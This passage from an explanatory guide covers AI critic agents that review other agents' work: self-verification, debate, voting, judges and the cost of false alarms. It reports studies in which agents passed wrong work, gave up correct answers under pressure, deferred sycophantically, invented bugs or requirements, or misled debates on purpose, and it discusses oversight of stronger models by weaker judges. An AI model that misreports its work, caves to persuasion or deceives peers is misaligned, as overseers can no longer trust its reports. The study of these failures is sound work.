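But the rule itself can be wrong. Salas later had separate AI agents prepare and review 30 sets of documents without seeing the contract. Matrix blocked all 30, including seven that the reviewers judged complete. After an attempted fix, it still admitted only three of 20 complete sets. Salas wrote the original test cases, and there were few of them, so they show how such a system can work but not how well it would work in a company. The failure is a good reason to try an evidence contract on reports that people have already accepted before using it to block new ones.

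### Checks that pass while the work is wrong

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026), Luo, Wei and colleagues measured how reliably a passed check indicates a correct solution. They ran ten models on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state, and graded it with the official test. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

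In 99.5% of runs, the agents checked their work after reaching a complete solution. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found far lower rates because they counted checks after individual edits. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 32% of all first solutions.

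Stronger models didn't catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to see. The solutions GPT-5.5 passed were still more likely to be correct (64%, against 30% for the smaller model) because more of its solutions were right to begin with.

These rates don't carry over directly to a separate checker of business reports, because the agents were doing coding tasks and checking their own work. Language models also labelled the agents' checks, with some errors. But checks outside coding can also be correct and still test the wrong thing. For example, a checker might correctly divide 46 by 36.8, get 1.25, and mark the 25% growth figure as supported without checking which years the two numbers come from.

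One defence is to ask, before running a test, whether the result would differ if the claim were false. If not, the test is worthless. Another is to slip in claims known to be wrong, as in the trial for choosing a checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives a reason to do so. The researchers deliberately altered a program that checks proofs, and the altered version still passed formal verification even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof.

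### Where the procedure stops working

Whether Birch is the "best" investment depends partly on what the owners want. If they prefer steady income to growth, Alder might be the better choice on the same figures. A checker can show how the ranking changes with the goal, but the owners have to choose the goal. Even apparently factual criteria leave room for judgement. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and all but three of the differences came from how the criterion was interpreted rather than what the evidence showed. In 48 of them, Sauron's interpretation was stricter.

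The 2030 forecast can't be tested yet. The checker can recalculate it, check its assumptions, and compare the company's earlier forecasts with what happened. It can also turn part of the forecast into a claim the company can check sooner, such as "Birch will have signed leases for nine new shops by March". None of this shows today whether the forecast is true, and a checker that had to choose between "supported" and "contradicted" might just reward the better-argued forecast.

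The procedure can also miss whatever the report leaves out. If the company's licence to use the Birch name ends in 2028 but the report doesn't mention the licence, the checker has no claim to test. The checkers in *VeriHarness* compared the finished work with the original request to find requirements that every attempt had missed, but that wouldn't help if the manager's request didn't mention licences either.

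A list of common failures might help identify what to check. When Zhang, Han and colleagues let the model add to its library of instructions from failures on practice tasks, its score on new tasks from banking, law and consulting rose by 6.8 points. A company could build a similar list from investments that went wrong, which might well include "check when the licences end". The list would still miss problems that nobody at the company had met before.

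The author agent's choice of sources can mislead even a careful checker. If it passes on only the three interviews that favour Birch, every quotation may be accurate but the overall picture still wrong. An agent may also find the right documents but not rely on them. In another of Salas's tests, a model with a search tool chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited documents that had no authority over the decision.

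*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) describes a medical system in which a checker decides which evidence to admit without seeing which answer the main model favours, so it can't select evidence to suit that answer. A brand checker could work the same way by reading all nine interviews and deciding which ones matter before it sees the recommendation. But if the company interviewed only its own staff, the checker can only report that customer interviews are missing, and someone still has to conduct them.

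## Ways to stage disagreement

A critic's objection can improve a report only if someone acts on it. In the churn example, the critic finds that a price cut began in the same month as the welcome emails. It could put that in writing and stop, argue the point with the author agent, or make its case to a judge. Ferrazzi and Smith recommend "structured disagreement" but don't choose between such procedures, which differ a good deal in how easily a persuasive author agent can win.

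### Assigned and sincere objectors

Companies tried assigning people to oppose ideas long before they had AI agents. Macmillan's *Chapter 29 Activities*, a textbook exercise, defines the two main methods. Devil's advocacy means raising concerns about an idea for the sake of argument, and dialectical inquiry also proposes a counter-solution. At the clothing company in the last section, a devil's advocate would argue against the plan to open 12 Birch shops, while an opponent in a dialectical inquiry would argue for investing in Cedar instead.

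Research on human groups mostly favours some opposition. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past studies both methods improved group performance compared with expert advice without conflict. Which method is better is less clear. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, called the earlier comparisons equivocal and suspected that the choice of task had biased them. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce their plans. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy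 and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the studies to try to resolve the dispute.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters if an objector is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low sum and read scripted arguments that appeared to come from the others. In some groups, one person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The wording was identical in both cases. When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had read the devil's advocate's arguments mostly came up with more support for their original view.

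*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent worked better than assigned dissent, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates the listener's own thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

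### What carries over to a model

Nemeth measured the effect on human listeners, so her results apply most directly to the manager who reads the critic's findings. A manager who knows that the critic is instructed to object to everything may dismiss its objections and feel surer of the report than before. The author agent isn't human, so these studies can't show whether it would respond differently to an assigned objection.

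If a critic must object whatever it finds, the manager also can't treat the objection itself as evidence of a problem and can learn only from its content. When a critic is free to report "no problems found", an objection is at least weak evidence of a problem. An agent that first worked out its own answer from the data and got a different one may be the closest thing to a sincere dissenter.

Models will disagree when told to. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. Before each reply, the software told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96% of replies, depending on the group. Under hostile instructions, they did so in only 10 to 19%. But a model's last answer matched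 its first in 92 to 97% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so keeping the same answer isn't a fault here. Still, the result means that a hostile critic's "I disagree" is poor evidence that the same model would have reached a different conclusion.

Requiring a critic to object has also worked badly on questions with correct answers. In a method called Multi-Persona, an "angel" gives an answer, a "devil" opposes it, and a judge decides. A version of the devil's prompt in *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) opens with "You disagree with my answer." In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested the method with four models on nine sets of questions. It did not significantly beat chain-of-thought prompting, which asks one model to reason step by step, in any of the 36 combinations. On a set of competition maths problems,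 GPT-4o-mini scored 52% with Multi-Persona and 73% with chain-of-thought. The method corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones. A critic should therefore be allowed to find nothing wrong.

### Four procedures

| Procedure | What goes in | Who speaks to whom | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single written critique | The artifact and the user's request | The critic writes once to the author agent or the manager | The critic delivers its findings |
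| Independent critics | The same material, given to each critic separately | The critics write to whoever merges the findings, and never to one another | A rule, a vote or another agent merges the findings |
| Exchange of replies | The artifact, then each side's latest reply | The critic and the author agent answer each other | They agree, or they reach a limit on rounds |
| Debate before a judge | A question and two opposing answers | Two debaters argue with each other, and a judge reads the arguments | The judge picks an answer |

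If the critic gives only one written critique, the author agent can't persuade it to change its mind, but everything then depends on that one review. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) compared several kinds of review on 105 programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The pass rate was 77% without review, 77% with one reviewer, and 75%, or about two fewer problems, with two independent reviewers whose findings were merged. A larger system called MARS reached 82%. It uses three reviewers who don't see one another's comments, a fourth agent that weighs their reviews, and up to two rounds of revision. The earlier coding experiment found larger gains from a separate critic, but that critic ran tests and used a different model.

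How a company merges the critics' findings also matters. If five critics read the churn report and only one notices the price cut, a majority vote would discard the best objection. Keeping every objection would preserve it, along with any false alarms. Voting makes more sense for judging a stated claim, such as whether churn fell from 5% to 4%. A new objection needs its own test, no matter how many critics raised it.

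### Debate or a vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, so each agent is both author and critic. A vote usually decides the final answer, which raises the question of how much the debate adds to voting alone.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared nine debate set-ups with a vote among five copies of a model, taken before any copy had seen another's answer, on seven sets of questions. The table gives the average share of correct answers for two small, openly available models.

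| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best debate set-up | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

When every Qwen agent could read all the other agents' answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of debate to 70.5% after five.

Voting's lead over debate is less general than the averages suggest. With Qwen, the lead comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate set-up scored 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and that debate set-up 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. It is fair to say that debate adds little to a vote, but whether it is worse depends on the task.

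Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Picture an agent's belief as an urn of balls, each standing for an answer. If six balls out of ten stand for the correct answer, the agent gives that answer with a probability of 60%. In each round, the agent reads the answers of *n* peers and adds one matching ball for each. Let *S* be the number of balls before the round, *p* the share that stand for the correct answer, and *c* the number of peers who gave the correct answer. The new share is:

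*p*′ = (*pS* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*)

If the peers are on average as likely as the agent to be right, the expected value of *c* is *np*. The expected new share is then (*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*), which equals *p*. A particular debate may push the agent towards the truth or away from it, but the average change in the share is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single agent, even without discussion. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. The gain is smaller when their errors are correlated.

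The agents in this model count each other's answers but never weigh the reasons for them, so the proof leaves out any effect a good argument might have. Still, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round in the experiments, which suggests that the model describes these small systems fairly well. Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which an agent kept its answer once it was correct. On formal logic, this version reached 68% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 50% in the ordinary debate. Running it requires knowing the answers, but a database query can play a similar role for a churn figure by establishing a result that later arguments can't change.

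Zhang, Cui and colleagues were similarly sceptical after testing a broader set of five debate methods, each with about six model calls per question. No method beat chain-of-thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations tested. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7% with chain-of-thought, 74.7% with the original debate method and 82.1% with a vote over its own repeated answers.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues see more promise in mixing models. When agents in the original debate method used GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random, their average over the nine sets rose to 76.7%. They compare this with 72.5%, the average of the two models' separate chain-of-thought scores. That baseline is rather low, because GPT-4o-mini's nine chain-of-thought scores average 77.0%, so the mixed debate roughly matched the better model alone.

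These results come from small or fairly old models, and a newer comparison that Qian cites found that which method did best depended on the computing budget. For a company, the kind of question tested matters more. In these tests, every agent has the same information, and many of the questions depend on a single piece of knowledge. In the churn example, however, the author agent has read the manager's messages, and the critic may have run queries that the author agent never tried. The agents can't share these facts with each other by voting.

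### Debate before a judge

Debate before a judge began as a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, in the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. Some of the best early support came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), which optimised debaters for persuasiveness and found that strong debate could help a judge tell true answers from false ones.

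*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found narrower benefits from debate. According to Qian's summary, debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read a source article that the judge couldn't. On tasks without that information gap, the results were mixed, and extra turns brought no significant benefit.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested judges much weaker than the experts advising them. They collected 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. A small model then had to choose an answer. In the debate, each expert defended its original answer for five turns and could not concede. In "disagreement resolution", the experts looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer.

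| What the judge read | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from each expert | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| A disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Jiang and colleagues stress the 12.9-point gap between debate and disagreement resolution. The results for separate arguments matter at least as much, because they show what the judge could learn without any conversation. Separate arguments beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set, and disagreement resolution beat separate arguments in nine. But a judge that always accepted the answer of the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution.

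The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also had little effect on the final answer. The experts ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607, so it was unlikely to catch any shared mistake. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on a wrong answer to the 88 hardest questions they discussed, even though one of them had started with the correct answer every time. The judge was right on only 39% of these questions after their conversation, compared with 58% when it read their separate arguments instead.

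In a further test, however, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three points with the two stronger judges, perhaps because they could follow the arguments and learn from the conflict. So a company has little reason to stage a debate if its judge is weak. If the judge is strong, the company could use an instruction from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) that requires debaters to name two to four concrete checks that would settle the dispute. The judge or another agent could then run those checks instead of grading how persuasively each side argued.

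### How replies draw a critic in

A critic that starts in a fresh context loses part of its isolation once it reads the author agent's first reply. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a debate procedure in which each agent writes its next answer from the question, its own last answer and the other agents' responses. The critic's next message therefore depends on the author agent's wording as well as the evidence.

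Agents can conform to one another when they share answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues give an example in which three agents were asked, "What is the feeling of one having fun?" Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, which left two for "laughter" and one for "pleasure". No agent had contributed a new fact, and each had mainly found a reason to accept what another had said.

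Such switches can matter even when they are rare. In Qian's two-member groups, models changed their answer in only 4 to 5% of comparisons between turns. The changes clustered in replies where a model strongly agreed with a peer that had just mildly disagreed with it. Models changed their answer in 55 to 100% of those replies, depending on the group. When a model mildly disagreed in return, it changed its answer at most 3% of the time.

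Researchers also describe this as sycophancy between agents. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave debaters different personas. Qian reports that they measured how often agents abandoned a correct position during a disagreement. This is a better measure for a checking system than the rate of agreement, because agreement is welcome when the critic was wrong. Changing the personas may not be enough. When Jiang and colleagues varied how sycophantic their experts were, the effects were mixed, and the experts resolved disagreements only slightly better.

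Critics may also defer to a model that sounds confident, whether or not it is right. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counts how often one model's reasoning led another to change its verdict on a photograph of a plant. Grok-4.20 changed Qwen-VL's verdict 324 times and revised its own in only 1.3% of cases, yet it was among the least accurate of the three models.

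Reasoning models might make better critics because they are harder to persuade. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that they resist persuasion better than other models, but also that they are much more persuasive when other models can read their reasoning. If both the author agent and the critic are reasoning models, the harness should probably leave the author agent's private reasoning out of the replies sent to the critic.

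If a procedure continues until the critic agrees, the critic may eventually drop sound objections. Suppose that each time a critic reads a rebuttal, it has a 20% chance of dropping a sound objection and a 50% chance of dropping an unsound one, and that it never raises a dropped objection again. After one reply, 80% of the sound objections and 50% of the unsound ones survive. After five, 33% (0.8⁵) of the sound objections and 3% (0.5⁵) of the unsound ones survive. The longer exchange removes nearly all the unsound objections, but also two-thirds of the sound ones. These rates are invented, but the example shows why a company should measure the two rates separately before adding rounds.

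Debate becomes less reliable when one agent sets out to mislead the others. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, placed a single adversarial agent in debates between language models. It used coherent, confident and misleading arguments rather than technical attacks on the other models. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%.

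Adding agents, adding rounds, or putting simple warnings in the prompts did not reliably protect the group from the adversary. Two techniques that normally improve answers, choosing the best of several candidates and looking up supporting documents, could make the adversary's flawed argument seem more credible, even when the documents were a poor match. An ordinary author agent isn't told to deceive, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a company. But an unintended mistake in fluent prose with several citations looks much the same to the critic as a deliberate one.

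### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review*, published in August 2026, tries to keep the benefit of an exchange while leaving the main agent out of it. The main agent writes a program, and a reviewer lists its faults. A critic then checks the review for false complaints and missed faults. The reviewer and critic exchange replies for up to five rounds. The main agent revises the program only after this exchange ends, and then a new review begins. The process stops if the reviewer and critic immediately agree that the program has no faults.

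This procedure passed 87% of the 105 programming problems, compared with 82% for MARS, and used three agents instead of five. The gap is about five problems, and Qiu and Gill give no margin of error for it.

The first version then came last in a test of the reviews themselves. The researchers used 100 real sets of proposed code changes and had GPT-5.2 match each method's comments to those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review scored an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. The records contain two kinds of failure. In one, the critic accepted all of the reviewer's tentative complaints and added a speculative one. In the other, the critic raised a real fault in changes the reviewer had approved, then gave way when the reviewer answered with a confident argument that cited no code. Qiu and Gill call this "false consensus". The author agent took no part in it, but the reviewer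 had its own review to defend, which was enough to cause persuasive lock-in between the reviewer and the critic.

Their remedy was to change the instructions. The critic now had to choose one of three responses:

- It agrees with the review.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a complaint.
- It has a concern but can't cite contradicting code.

If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise the complaint to account for it. If the critic raised a concern without citing code, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed the fault, or find code that refuted it and drop the complaint. A confident argument alone was no longer enough. With the same agents and the new rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the best of the methods tested.

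That is encouraging, but Qiu and Gill wrote the rules after studying failures on this test, so the gain may be smaller on new code. The scoring also counts a valid comment as wrong if the human reviewers didn't make it.

On 500 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the main agent without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unreviewed agent. In one task, settings for a chart disappeared after a reset. The reviewer at first accepted a repair that restored the settings afterwards, but the critic pointed to the reset itself, and the final repair passed. In another task, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately. Nobody had requested support for this, but the critic did not challenge the question. The main agent then treated it as a requirement and added the feature,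 and the repair failed.

The evidence rule should partly suit business reports. A critic that objects to the claim that churn fell "because of our new welcome emails" could cite the price list and the date of the price cut. Without evidence that something else lowered churn, it would have to label its objection a concern. But the rule for concerns depends on there being evidence to settle them, which is more likely for code than for a customer database. A business version would also need the "cannot confirm" verdict.

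### When the author agent should reply

Replies are useful when the author agent has facts the critic lacks. For example, if the critic objects that free trials are missing, the author agent can resolve the objection in one reply if it can quote the manager's message that excluded them. This fits Kenton's results, where debate helped most when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't.

When both agents have the same files, a reply from the author agent adds much less. The author agent can explain the evidence again, perhaps more persuasively, but the critic could already read it. The reply mostly exposes the critic to the author agent's defence, which context isolation was meant to keep out.

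The harness can enforce this distinction with fairly little overhead. It could allow the author agent one reply per objection and require the reply to cite something the critic can open or run, such as a message, a query or a signed document. The critic would then either withdraw the objection and name the evidence that settled it, or let it stand. The process would end whether or not the agents agreed, and open objections would go to the decision-maker with the author agent's evidence attached.

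A fresh agent could also replace the original critic and read the objection and the cited evidence. It would have no earlier concession to stay consistent with, but this requires another review. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a related design to find software defects. Agents try to disprove each reported defect at a series of gates, and reviewers with fresh contexts are added to reduce the influence of earlier judgements.

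In the churn case, the author agent might reply that the price cut applied only to customers in Germany and attach the price list. The critic can then recalculate churn without the German customers. If churn still fell from 5% to 4%, the price cut doesn't explain the drop, and the critic should withdraw that objection. The critic still has no proof that the emails worked. If the author agent instead replies that the price cut was modest and that customers value a warm welcome, the critic has nothing new to test, and the objection should stand.

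## False alarms, misses and cost

When an objection stands, someone has to check whether it is right. A critic that objects more often catches more errors but also creates more of this work, so a company needs to measure both to tell whether the critic is worth running.

### Precision and recall

Suppose an author agent's reports contain 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A critic flags 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. It therefore raises 30 flags, of which 12 are right and 18 are false alarms, and misses 8 errors.

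The critic's recall (the share of errors it finds) is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is 12/30, or 40%. Its false-alarm rate (the share of correct claims it flags) is 18/180, or 10%. A vendor can truthfully advertise that 10% rate even though 18 of the critic's 30 flags, or 60%, are false alarms.

With *p* for the share of claims that are wrong, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

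precision = *p*·*r* / (*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Now the company switches to a better author agent, which gets only 4 of the 200 claims wrong, and keeps the critic.

| | 20 wrong claims | 4 wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, on average | 12 | 2.4 |
| False alarms | 18 | 19.6 |
| Precision | 40% | 11% |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 1.6 |
| Share of passed claims that are wrong | 4.7% | 0.9% |

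Only about one flag in nine is now correct, because the critic works as before but has fewer errors to find and a slightly larger number of correct claims to flag by mistake. Its recall may also drop if the better author's remaining errors are harder to detect.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this effect in tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the bad references and flagged 15% of the good ones. If 2% of references were bad, which is a realistic rate, about one in nine of its flags would be right. Across 13 tools, the false-alarm rate ranged from 4% to 70%. For the tools that flagged the most, fewer than one flag in 35 would be right at the same 2% rate.

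Low precision can end a review programme. Agarwal reports that curl, a free program for transferring data, permanently ended its rewards for reporting security flaws after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *L* be the loss the company avoids by catching an error, *c* the cost of handling a flag, and *k* the cost of running the check on one claim. The check is worth running if:

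*p*·*r*·*L* > (*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)·*c* + *k*

The left side is the average loss avoided per claim. The bracket on the right is the chance that the critic flags a claim, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose an undetected error costs $500 on average, an analyst spends $40 worth of time on each flag, and the check costs $2 per claim. If 10% of claims are wrong and the critic catches 60% of those, it avoids 0.1 × 0.6 × $500 = $30 in losses per claim. It flags 15% of all claims, so reviewing flags costs 0.15 × $40 = $6 per claim. After subtracting that and the $2 check, the company gains $22 per claim. If only 2% of claims are wrong, the critic avoids $6 in losses per claim, but reviewing flags costs $4.40 and the check still costs $2, so the company loses 40 cents per claim.

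It could halve the critic's false-alarm rate, which would turn the loss into a gain of $1.56, or it could check only the claims that matter most. At an error rate of 2%, the check breaks even when an error costs about $533, so checking a forecast behind a large investment is still worthwhile. The computing cost is often the smaller problem. In the coding experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a separate critic and the revisions it caused added at most 25% to the total cost.

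The formula assumes that every correct flag leads to a correct repair. If only half do, the left side halves, and the gain is only $7 per claim even in the first case.

### When a false alarm spoils a correct claim

A false alarm can introduce an error into a correct report, as well as waste an analyst's time. Suppose the churn report correctly gives a rate of 4%, but the critic wrongly objects that the figure leaves out paused accounts. The author agent then changes the rate to 5% to satisfy the objection.

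Let *h* be the share of false alarms that end this way. If each such error also costs *L*, the right side of the condition gains the term (1 − *p*)·*f*·*h*·*L*. With *h* at 20%, the term adds $9 per claim in the first case and $9.80 in the second. The check still pays for itself in the first case, but the loss in the second grows from 40 cents to $10.20 per claim.

The share of false alarms in which the author agent spoils a correct claim, *h*, matters more when objections go straight to that agent, because no person filters out the false alarms first. Suppose this cuts the cost of handling a flag from $40 to $1. If 2% of claims are wrong, the check gains $3.89 per claim before subtracting the damage from spoiled claims. Each percentage point of *h* reduces that gain by 49 cents, so the check stops saving money once *h* reaches about 8%.

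Some models probably exceed that. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", though the test used only 20 correct answers per model, so that is four answers. It rarely did so when the critique addressed its reasoning instead of suggesting that the answer was wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled replays on 11 leading models. On questions with a true answer, one model worked out the answer again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Because models differ in this way, a company can't apply one model's *h* to another.

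The better the author agent, the more correct claims there are to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 openly available models reconsider their own answers, and separated the share of wrong answers they repaired from the share of right answers they ruined:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × repair rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

| Model and task | Right at first | Repair rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
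|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still ended up worse because it had so many right answers to begin with. These models had no outside critic, so we can't use the rates to predict how an author agent would respond to a specific objection, but the formula also applies to that case.

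As a safeguard, the author agent could record how sure it is of each claim, and why, before it reads any objections. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that evaluates its work only after reading a complaint may discount its earlier checks and drift towards agreeing with the complaint. For the better author agent above, 89% of objections are mistaken, so it needs good reasons to change anything.

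### Bugs found and bugs invented

OpenAI's early study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off between catching real errors and reporting invented ones. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT towards critiques that people would rate highly.

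Contractors judged the critiques without knowing who had written them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes per example on the same kind of code. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the model's critique to a human's 63% of the time. But the models invented far more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than the human reviewers did. CriticGPT did so less than ordinary ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still call its rate "quite high".

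Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues had the software generate 28 candidate critiques for each program and pick the one with the highest total of predicted rating plus a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers didn't know which balance was best. A company that knows its costs can use the break-even condition to choose.

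People working with CriticGPT caught a similar number of bugs to the model alone but reported fewer invented problems, often by deleting some of the critic's comments. This is the best early evidence for having a person filter objections before anyone acts on them.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic helped people find errors, but about three-quarters of its objections to these answers were minor or wrong.

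### False alarms in newer systems

Newer measurements report the two error rates separately, and the rates vary widely. The table's short programs come from Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, and its references come from the *HALLMARK* test. The planning models come from *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) and are sets of equations, with planted mistakes, that a company might use to schedule production.

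| Checker | Material | Errors caught | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | Short programs | 98% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | Short programs | 100% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | Short programs | 98% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation and fix | Short programs | 99% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Planning models | 92% | 20% |
| Set of automatic tests | Planning models | 48% | 0% |
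| Claude Opus 4.7 | References | 91% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | References | 91% | 70% |

In Jin and Chen's tests, GPT-4o rejected more correct programs when it also had to give reasons and repair what it rejected. Its false alarms rose from 43 to 120, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero. In about half of the mistaken rejections across five models, the model claimed a logic error, often with no example that would prove it, and in another 14% it invented a requirement. The models couldn't run the programs. Requiring a failing case with every objection would probably remove many of these false alarms, as the evidence rule did in *Adversarial Review*.

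Access to data doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. In the *HALLMARK* test, letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up references in databases more than tripled its false-alarm rate. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from some databases. A business checker could make the same mistake with a customer who appears in the billing system but not on the marketing list.

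The researchers got much better results when a rule-based program checked references first and sent only uncertain cases to a language model. The best such combination caught 99% of bad references and flagged 4% of good ones. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test. Even with these results, only about one flag in three would be correct if 2% of references were bad.

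Makers of commercial code reviewers mostly publish figures on how users react. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI tuned its reviewer for precision over recall to keep developers' trust, and that its own programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. Anthropic claims in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. It told VentureBeat, for *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code*, that "incorrect" means an engineer closed the comment without fixing anything, so a false alarm that an engineer simply ignored would not count. Neither figure measures precision or how many errors the reviewer missed.

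### Voting and trying again

One way to reduce both kinds of error is to ask several checkers and count their votes. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, combine voting with regeneration:

1. A model writes an answer.
2. *n* checkers, all sessions of one model, judge it separately.
3. If at least *k* of them approve, the system releases the answer.
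4. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer and the vote starts again.

Suppose each checker approves a particular bad answer with probability *a*, and release requires a share β of the votes, where β is larger than *a*. The chance that the bad answer passes is at most e^(−*nD*), with:

*D* = β·ln(β/*a*) + (1 − β)·ln((1 − β)/(1 − *a*))

Because *D* is positive, each additional checker cuts this limit by the same percentage. If checkers approve good answers at a rate above β, nearly all good answers pass once *n* is large, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to *n*. The failure rate (the share of released answers that are bad) therefore falls exponentially as cost rises.

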